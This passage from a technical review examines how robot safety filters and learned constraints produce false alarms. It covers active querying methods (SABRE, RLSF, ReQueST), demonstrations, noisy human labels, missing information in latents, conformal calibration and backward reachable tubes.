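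4. Discard the candidates that the answers contradict.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then return to step 1.
6. After enough rounds, train the robot on its real task, again using only policies that every remaining candidate considers safe.

If the true rule is among the candidates and the answers are correct, the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training. It also needs one policy that its designers know to be safe, such as standing still, so that a safe action is always available.

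Until it has answers, SABRE is as cautious as the rule "wet or cart", because a single remaining candidate can veto an action. Bennett and colleagues prove a limit on the reward that this caution can cost:

loss from unresolved disputes ≤ H·U.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, the reward per step is between 0 and 1, and U is the highest probability that any truly safe policy would meet a disputed state. The bound holds because a safe policy can follow its normal course until it meets a disputed state and then switch to the known safe policy, which loses at most the reward for the whole episode. With five steps and a 2% chance of meeting a disputed state, the loss is at most 0.1. Step 2 sends the robot towards disputed states to reduce U, and disputed states that no safe policy would meet don't count towards U.

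The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, much as it does for the midpoint questions about distance. Cutting the acceptable loss to a tenth requires at least ten times as many episodes but increases the number of questions far less.

The only test of SABRE was a small artificial task with four actions and five steps per episode. One route gave high reward but little information about safety, and another gave low reward but provided that information quickly. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with about the same reward as a standard program that ignored safety, so it can't have avoided much that was useful. Its questions covered roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, which is about 70 questions if the figure counts only actions taken, or 280 if it counts all four actions in each state.

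The candidate rules in this test were all linear and included the true rule. Bennett and colleagues call the need to include the true rule a major limitation. If it is missing, the remaining candidates may all give the same wrong answer about an action, and the robot would then neither ask about the action nor avoid it.

### One answer for a whole run

Judging individual actions is tedious, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) lets an evaluator label long stretches of a run, or the whole run, at once. The evaluator labels a stretch "unsafe" if anything unsafe happened in it.

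The RLSF method selects novel runs for an evaluator to judge. It gives each state a short code by multiplying the state by a random matrix and keeping only the signs of the results, so similar states tend to get the same code. A state is novel if its code doesn't appear in any run the evaluator has already seen, and the evaluator judges every run with at least a set number of novel states. Fewer runs qualify as the robot's behaviour settles down. In one comparison, RLSF used roughly 1,950 evaluated runs and did better than random or uncertainty-based selection with a budget of 2,000, although each result is an average over only three training runs.

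The difficulty is to work out which step made a run unsafe. In principle, the probability that a run is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, but that product vanishes in long runs. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is 0.7%. Training on it was unstable, so RLSF gives every step the label of the stretch it belongs to. With enough data, the estimated probability that step x is safe becomes

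p(x) = n_safe(x) / ( n_safe(x) + n_unsafe(x) ),

where the two counts record how often x appears in stretches labelled safe and unsafe. The program treats x as unsafe if p(x) is below one half.

With correct labels, an unsafe step never appears in a safe stretch, so the program always marks it unsafe. Its errors on steps it has seen are therefore all false alarms. Suppose the delivery robot passes a cart on a dry floor in 30 runs and later slips on water in 20 of them. Then p(x) is 1/3, and the program marks passing the cart as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer with more data, but 300 more of these runs would leave p(x) at 1/3 unless the robot slipped in a smaller share of them.

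Longer stretches make the problem worse. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a typical safe step appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones once a stretch has 70 steps or more. For stretches of 1,000 steps, a 0.07% chance per step has the same effect. Chirra and colleagues faced this problem in simulated driving, where the untrained car was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to label every long stretch unsafe. They went back to a label for each step in that task and in four others, where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly.

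The table gives the number of labels for five tasks. The last column compares the average reward with a demanding standard, the reward from the best single run of a program given the true costs.

| Task | What each label covers | Runs shown | Labels | Reward compared with known costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with speed limit | Whole run | 4,170 | 4,170 | 94% |
| Hopper with speed limit | Whole run | 1,925 | 1,925 | 83% |
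| Car circling between boundaries | Whole run | 1,063 | 1,063 | 65% |
| Small robot reaching a goal | One step | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 94% |
| Car pushing a block | One step | 3,368 | 3.4 million | 50% |

In the circling car task, there was a strong bias towards false alarms. Raising the cost limit to compensate improved the car's reward, but nobody can know in advance how far to raise the limit without allowing real violations.

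Chirra and colleagues found that their robots became too cautious when trained on only the most recent labels. They suspect this is partly due to the same cycle that keeps the delivery robot away from carts, in which a robot avoids the cases that would correct it. Asking people about novel runs doesn't break the cycle, because those runs still come from the robot's own behaviour.

### Questions about events that never happened

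A program can escape the cycle by inventing the case it asks about. Reddy and colleagues train a model of how the environment works and use it to make up trajectories, so a person can judge a dry trip past a cart even if the robot has never made one. Their method, ReQueST, searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the model's estimate of how likely the trajectory is. The weight λ controls how realistic the result must be. The usefulness score J takes four forms, and the program makes one trajectory for each:

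- High disagreement between the classifiers, to settle open cases.
- High predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the program considers good.
- Low predicted reward, to check what it considers dangerous.
- High novelty, to cover unfamiliar ground.

The user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains its classifiers and makes new trajectories. The low-reward trajectories are the most promising for finding overbroad avoidance, because they show the user what the program would avoid most strongly. If the user labels one of these steps neutral, the program has found a hard negative without carrying out the action.

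Researchers tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task, designed as a sanity check in which invented cases were bound to help. The robot trained in one corner of a map and was then tested near a trap in the opposite corner. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any of them while learning the reward, and its robot never entered the trap. Programs that asked only about real trips recognised none of the unsafe states, and their robots failed 75% of the time. When the robots were tested from their training corner, ReQueST did no better than the other programs and sometimes did worse.

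The published error rates count unsafe states that the program recognised and bad states that it called good. Neither rate measures how often it called a safe state unsafe, so the study does not show how well ReQueST corrects false alarms.

ReQueST also needs data to build its model of the environment. In these experiments the data came mostly from random actions, which could be dangerous on a real robot. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, or reusing one model for many tasks.

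### Asking for a demonstration

A person can show the robot how to get from one place to another instead of judging a case. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the program chooses the start and the goal, and uses the same inference as the methods that learn from an expert's detours.

The program represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. It fits the model to the places where earlier demonstrations touched the constraint, then draws several plausible boundaries from it. On each boundary, it finds the most uncertain point and picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch that point. The right pair depends on whether the obstacle bulges outwards or curves inwards there, so the program tries one pair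 for each possibility.

On a simulated quadcopter, the resulting map misclassified 0.81% of 27,000 test points, compared with 5.77% when the starts and goals were random. For three obstacles and a simulated wheeled vehicle, the error rates were 0% to 0.44%, compared with 0.88% to 5.08%. Most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles. The printed maps show fewer false alarms and misses, but Qiu and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two.

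An optimisation program computed these demonstrations, so they satisfied the method's assumptions. A human demonstrator may take a less efficient path, as the drivers in Chou and colleagues' earlier study did. Some requests may also be impossible to fulfil, because the algorithm accepts some starting points whose estimated probability of being safe is as low as 30%.

### Asking which features matter

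A question about a feature can eliminate more rules than a question about a case. If a person says that carts never matter, the robot can discard "cart", "wet or cart" and "wet and cart", leaving only "wet". If four features always changed together and only one of them matters, four questions about features are enough, compared with 14 about cases. If two features matter, four rules remain after the feature questions, and two more questions about cases determine which rule is right.

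In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) work out which features a policy should use by asking about specific cases. In one example, a program learns to drive from video that shows a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program may learn to brake only when the light is on. They train a single network to work with any subset of the features, so that each subset gives a different policy. They then find the states where these policies disagree most, ask an expert what to do there, and favour the subsets whose policies match the answers. A failure classifier could use the same approach to choose between "wet" and "cart". The method needs features that it can switch on and off separately, which raw images don't provide.

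Asking about a feature directly requires the person to know which details the system is reacting to. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng et al., 2023) helps users identify these details by showing them a counterfactual demonstration, an altered version of the failed task in which the robot would have succeeded. If the robot fails to fetch a red mug but would have fetched a blue one, the user can say that the colour doesn't matter. The system then trains on copies of the user's demonstrations with the colour changed. One answer produces many counterfactual variants, and the editor no longer has to guess which details are incidental. In experiments with real users, this approach reduced the number of demonstrations needed to adapt the robot.

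A general answer can also be wrong in particular cases. A person who says that carts don't matter is probably thinking of a wide corridor, but the robot would also apply that answer to a cart in a narrow doorway, which may be a hazard. Asking the person about a few cases from unusual settings would check whether the answer holds there.

### Real people and simulated answers

In the experiments on SABRE, RLSF and ReQueST, programs gave every answer according to the true safety rule or reward. Real users can misunderstand a question, contradict themselves or get tired.

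*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of feedback with 15 people. The participants watched a robot and corrected its direction whenever they thought it necessary, without being asked by the robot. The robot uses the direction of each correction, but not its strength, to rule out some of the possible constraints. It then continues with a constraint from the middle of those that remain.

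| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flying through a gate | 89.3% of 150 | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaching through a slot | 89.3% of 150 | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water while moving | 84.0% of 75 | 6.9 |

These numbers are very small compared with RLSF's thousands of labelled runs. One reason is that the constraint was a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, so the robot had only a few weights to learn. A neural network has many more, and this study provides no evidence that 16 corrections would be enough to train one.

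The drone could also succeed at the task without learning an accurate boundary. Its targets were all higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge, where people corrected it. The learned boundary was accurate there but not at the bottom edge. The method also assumes that corrections steer the robot towards safety, so it suits robots that take too many risks. If a robot is too cautious to enter a safe corridor, a person may need to push it towards what it has learned to treat as dangerous, which violates that assumption.

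Labeling time seriously limits the methods that need a label for every step. At one label per second, the 7.9 million labels for the small robot's task would take a person about 55 forty-hour weeks. Watching the walker's 4,170 runs at 20 seconds each would take about 23 hours, which is feasible but long for one constraint on one robot. RLSF can spread that time over more robots and tasks by reusing a learned constraint. A constraint learned with a simple robot worked about as well as the true one for a four-legged robot on two similar tasks, without any new labels.

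### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

The most informative cases tend to lie near the boundary, where people are also most likely to disagree. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time about each of the two questions on wet floors and carts. The chance that both answers are right is only 64%. A method such as SABRE, which discards every candidate that an answer contradicts, would never recover from a mistake. Asking three people each question and taking the majority raises the chance to 80%, and asking five raises it to 89% but takes ten answers instead of two. Lowering the weight of contradicted candidates instead of discarding them would mean that later answers could restore the true rule.

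More votes help only if people make independent mistakes about the same standard, and sometimes their standards differ. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot delivering food to restaurant tables. Some diners don't mind it coming within a foot or two, while others want it further away. A majority vote would choose a distance that makes some of them uncomfortable. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a user's intention as a range of acceptable constraints and stop when the robot's constraint falls within that range. With several users, a designer still has to decide whose range to use, or let the robot keep a separate boundary for each person.

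For some ambiguous cases, a person's answer doesn't help the robot learn. A blurred camera image may get a danger score near 0.5 however many examples the robot has seen, so uncertainty sampling keeps choosing images like it. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) documented this problem in programs that answer questions about pictures. Active learning often did no better than random selection, because it tended to select examples that the programs could not learn, such as questions that required outside knowledge. Removing these examples from the pool made active learning more efficient.

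Invented cases are especially likely to be hard for people to judge. When Reddy and colleagues let their method, ReQueST, ignore realism in a car-racing game, the images were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when it was limited to events that were possible in the game. In a test with handwritten digits, choosing images for their novelty helped at first but later wasted questions on grainy images that resembled digits the user had already labelled.

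Letting people answer "can't tell" keeps ambiguous cases from entering the training data with guessed labels. These answers can also show when to stop asking questions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users look at the cases the program is least certain about. If people can judge them easily, the program can still learn from more questions. If people also find them ambiguous, further questions will add little, and someone has to decide how the system should treat those cases.

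## What better data cannot repair

Counterfactual variants, hard negatives, permitted examples and people's answers all give a failure classifier better labels. Better labels can't help if the classifier receives the same input for a safe case and an unsafe one. They can do harm if the cases that look wrongly flagged are ones where failure is already unavoidable.

### Safe and unsafe cases in one cell

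A robot that plans from camera images usually uses a network called an encoder to compress each observation into a list of numbers, the latent. A safety filter often takes the latent as input instead of the image. If the latent leaves out the block in the maze, the filter makes the same decision whether or not the block is in the ball's way. Training on both scenes with their correct labels can only teach the filter to assign each a danger probability of 0.5. Adding more examples moves both probabilities together, down for permitted examples and up for failures.

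Mootz and colleagues measure how much caution a latent forces on a filter. Latents are continuous, so two recorded steps almost never match exactly. The researchers therefore group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. If cell j holds a_j safe steps and b_j unsafe ones,

overlap = (Σ a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (Σ a_j over all cells).

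A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe step must refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, including the safe steps there. Its false-alarm rate on the data is therefore at least the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum.

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps | Decision | Safe steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | Allow | 0 |
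| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse | 30 |
| C | 10 | 8 | Refuse | 10 |

Here the filter must refuse 40 of 100 safe steps. Allowing cell B would reduce that to 10, but would let through 2 of the 10 unsafe steps. With more data, the filter would still have to refuse all 40. If developers add 100 easy safe steps to cell A, the overlap falls to 20% because the total number of safe steps has grown. If they instead mine 60 hard negatives from cells B and C, the overlap rises to 62.5%.

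Within a cell, a trained classifier can do better than a filter that makes one decision per cell, because it uses the exact latent and action. If the two unsafe steps in cell B lie close together, the classifier can refuse the area around them and allow the rest. On the best latent that Mootz and colleagues tested, the per-cell filter refused 42% to 44% of safe steps in new data, while a trained classifier refused 16.1% with slightly more misses. But the classifier cannot separate a safe case from an unsafe one when their latents and actions are identical.

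The overlap also depends on cell size. Dividing that same latent into 50, 100 and 200 cells gave overlaps of about 53%, 45% and 37%. The measure is therefore useful for comparing latents divided into the same number of cells, but it does not predict a trained filter's false-alarm rate.

### Why a conformal threshold turns lost information into false alarms

For an allowed miss rate δ, Mootz and colleagues set the conformal threshold at the k-th lowest danger score among n held-out unsafe actions, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest k, which has a probability of at most k/(n + 1), and therefore at most δ. With their 598 actions and δ = 2%, the limit is 11/599, or 1.8%. A 2% limit requires at least 49 actions, because k would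 be zero with fewer.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. Random scores would satisfy the 2% limit, but the filter would refuse about 98% of all actions, including the safe ones. So a latent that lacks the relevant information can pass calibration and produce a very cautious filter. The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets and all kinds of danger, so a filter can miss one kind much more than 2% of the time.

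### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in their maze, using the same recorded runs and the same planner for each. The planner relies on a world model, a network that predicts how the latent will change.

- In the first design, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns from its fixed latent.
- In the second, the labels also enter the world model's training through an extra term in the loss.
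- In the third, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone. The filter reads this encoder's latent, while the planner keeps using the original one.

The table adds a reference filter that reads the true state, including the block's position, from the simulator. All the filters have a 2% limit on misses.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Dangers from the block let through | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
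|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 96–97% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder's latent | 44–46% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |
| True state | not reported | not reported | 25.9% | 74% |

Joint training used the same safety labels as the separate encoder, but the labels barely helped. Moving the block shifted the jointly trained encoding of the scene by only about 1% of the typical distance between different dangerous scenes, compared with 88% for the separate encoder. Labels can therefore repair a representation, but only if training makes the encoder keep the missing feature.

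The filter on the planner's latent missed 1.8% of all dangers, which was within its limit, but it missed 15.3% of those caused by the block. The reference filter had complete information but refused more safe actions than the filter with the separate encoder, so lost information isn't the only cause of false alarms. They can also occur because a complete description is hard for a small classifier to use.

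These results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two latents were each trained once. In the planning test, the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier, which rejected 19.4% of safe actions. With this filter, 6% of runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two designs.

### When the sensors do not show the danger

A new encoder can recover only what the sensors record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The tilt causes a spill only if the bottle contains rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle, so the data already contained plenty of harmless examples.

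The researchers calibrated two filters, each meant to let through about 12% of spills. One used only the camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. They then tested each filter on 50 pours with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Sensors | Pours from a full bottle refused | Pours from an empty bottle refused |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 86% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 86% | 40% |

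The camera-only filter refused harmless pours almost as often as dangerous ones. Before calibration, its model had given a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. Calibration reduced these misses by adding false alarms. The touch sensor allowed the filter to tell many of the empty bottles from full ones.

In a second task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax got hotter than 72°C. Kim and colleagues trained one model to reconstruct infrared images, which show temperature, from ordinary camera images, its only input during use. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 for a filter trained without infrared. But it acted earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than a filter with a live infrared camera. The extra training data helped the model learn that lifting the pan prevents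 overheating, but couldn't supply the wax's current temperature during use.

The same limit applies to language models when permission depends on who is asking. Anthropic's exemption for verified defenders supplies information about the requester that the prompt lacks.

### The price of a hidden quantity

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculate how much caution missing information requires. Let h(x) be the true safety margin of state x, which is negative when the state is unsafe. Several states may share a latent z, and x_z is one of them, chosen as a reference. The "fiber defect" is

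D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) among reachable states x with latent z.

Safety can fall below the reference value without any change in the latent, and a filter that has to guarantee safety must allow for the largest such drop. In an example adapted from the paper, the system is safe when h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·tanh(x₂) is at least 0, and the filter can see the position x₁ but not x₂. Since tanh(x₂) can come arbitrarily close to 1, the filter has to stop at x₁ = 0.5. When x₂ is 0, the system is safe up to x₁ = 1, so the filter gives up half of the range from 0 to 1.

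If a quantity missing from the latents can reduce safety without limit, no safety margin is large enough. Researchers simulated a cart balancing a pole on a short track, with an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and rate of turn. Two runs had identical latents and actions throughout, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. No monitor that uses only the latents and actions could distinguish the two runs.

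Mootz and colleagues also trained encoders on the cart's full state, with and without a loss term that rewards keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The term reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. However, the world model's prediction error was slightly larger on average for the better encoders, so a low prediction error is poor evidence that a latent contains what a safety filter needs.

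### States from which failure is certain

A constraint can also look too broad because someone compares it with the wrong target. Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the wall and can't turn away, it can no longer avoid a collision. A constraint that flags this state is right for this robot, even though it looks too broad on a map of the walls.

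Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from an expert's detours. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions this method recovers the backward reachable tube of the failure set F, not just F itself. F is the set of states in which failure has already happened. The tube contains every state from which no way of acting can guarantee avoiding F under the worst disturbances, such as wind.

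In the proof, an expert who never enters F can never enter the tube either, because failure would then follow. Forbidding the whole tube therefore rules out no policy that avoids F, so the expert's best policy is the same whether the constraint forbids F or the whole tube. Safe demonstrations alone can't reveal which constraint the expert had in mind.

The learner then trains a classifier to separate the states that an unconstrained robot visits from those that the expert visits. The best such classifier gives state s the score

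ĉ(s) = log[ρ_free(s) / ρ_expert(s)],

where the two ρ terms measure how often the unconstrained robot and the expert visit s. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the score is finite, provided that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. The theorem secures this by assuming that the expert acts with some randomness.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result with about 200 demonstrations of a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle. The learned regions resembled the tubes computed from the car's known dynamics, and the tube was larger for a car with less control over its speed and steering. The evidence is mainly a visual comparison of maps. The same ambiguity should affect CF-KKT, which Zhang and colleagues also train on safe demonstrations.

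Real demonstrations rarely cover every safe state, and the gaps cause the learned constraint to flag states that are actually safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) simulates a robot that can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle. The learned constraint covered the obstacle correctly but also flagged distant ground where the expert had not driven. More demonstrations there could correct this error.

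Labelling states inside a true tube "safe" would be dangerous. Developers who collect every flagged state without a collision as a hard negative would label the robot 1.5 metres from the wall as safe, and a person judging a still photograph might do the same. A classifier retrained on those labels would warn the robot too late for it to stop.

### The same constraint on another robot

The tube depends on how a robot moves. A second delivery robot that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs only 0.5 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. The first robot's constraint would still keep it 2 metres from the wall at that speed, and would limit it to 1 metre per second at half a metre from the wall, although 2 would be safe.

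Moving a constraint the other way, from the faster-braking robot to the slower-braking one, causes a different problem. A planner with a model of the slower-braking robot's dynamics can use the smaller forbidden region and still brake in time. But a filter that checks only whether the current state is forbidden would start braking at 0.5 metres, when the robot needs 2 metres to stop.

Qadri and colleagues argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one also causes excess caution, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the less agile robot's tube contains the moderately agile robot's tube. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile robot can stay outside indefinitely, so it can also avoid the smaller tube without giving up any safe state. Only a move to a more agile robot necessarily rules out safe states. They did not test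 any of these transfers in experiments.

To recover the failure set itself, they suggest learning a separate constraint for each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two delivery robots at 2 metres per second, this would leave the last 0.5 metres before the wall. If the constraints are accurate, the remaining set can't be smaller than the most agile robot's tube.

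### Checks before collecting more data

Developers can first check whether the flagged cases are really safe by placing a sample of them in a simulator with the dynamics of the robot in use and applying the best available recovery, such as full braking. If the recovery works reliably, the flag was a false alarm, but a failed recovery doesn't prove the case unsafe, because a better recovery might exist. Mootz and colleagues built this test into their maze labels, which mark an action unsafe if the ball touches anything during the action or the ten braking steps after it.

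For confirmed false alarms, developers can build pairs of scenes that differ only in the cause of danger, then train classifiers on different descriptions of those scenes. The first description in this table that lets a classifier tell apart the two scenes in held-out pairs suggests what to change.

| Description that separates the pairs | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The existing latent | The classifier's training data or threshold | Add targeted examples or recalibrate |
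| A new encoder's latent, from the same sensors | The existing encoder drops the cause | Retrain the encoder or add a separate one |
| Only the simulator's true state | The sensors don't show the cause | Add a sensor or accept a wider margin |
| None of these | Faulty labels, people who disagree about the cases, or a weak classifier | Check the labels, then the classifier |

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this test when most recorded cases are safe. In Kim and colleagues' wax task, a simple classifier detected overheating from ordinary camera images with 87% accuracy. When they gave the safe and overheated groups equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 98% for infrared images.
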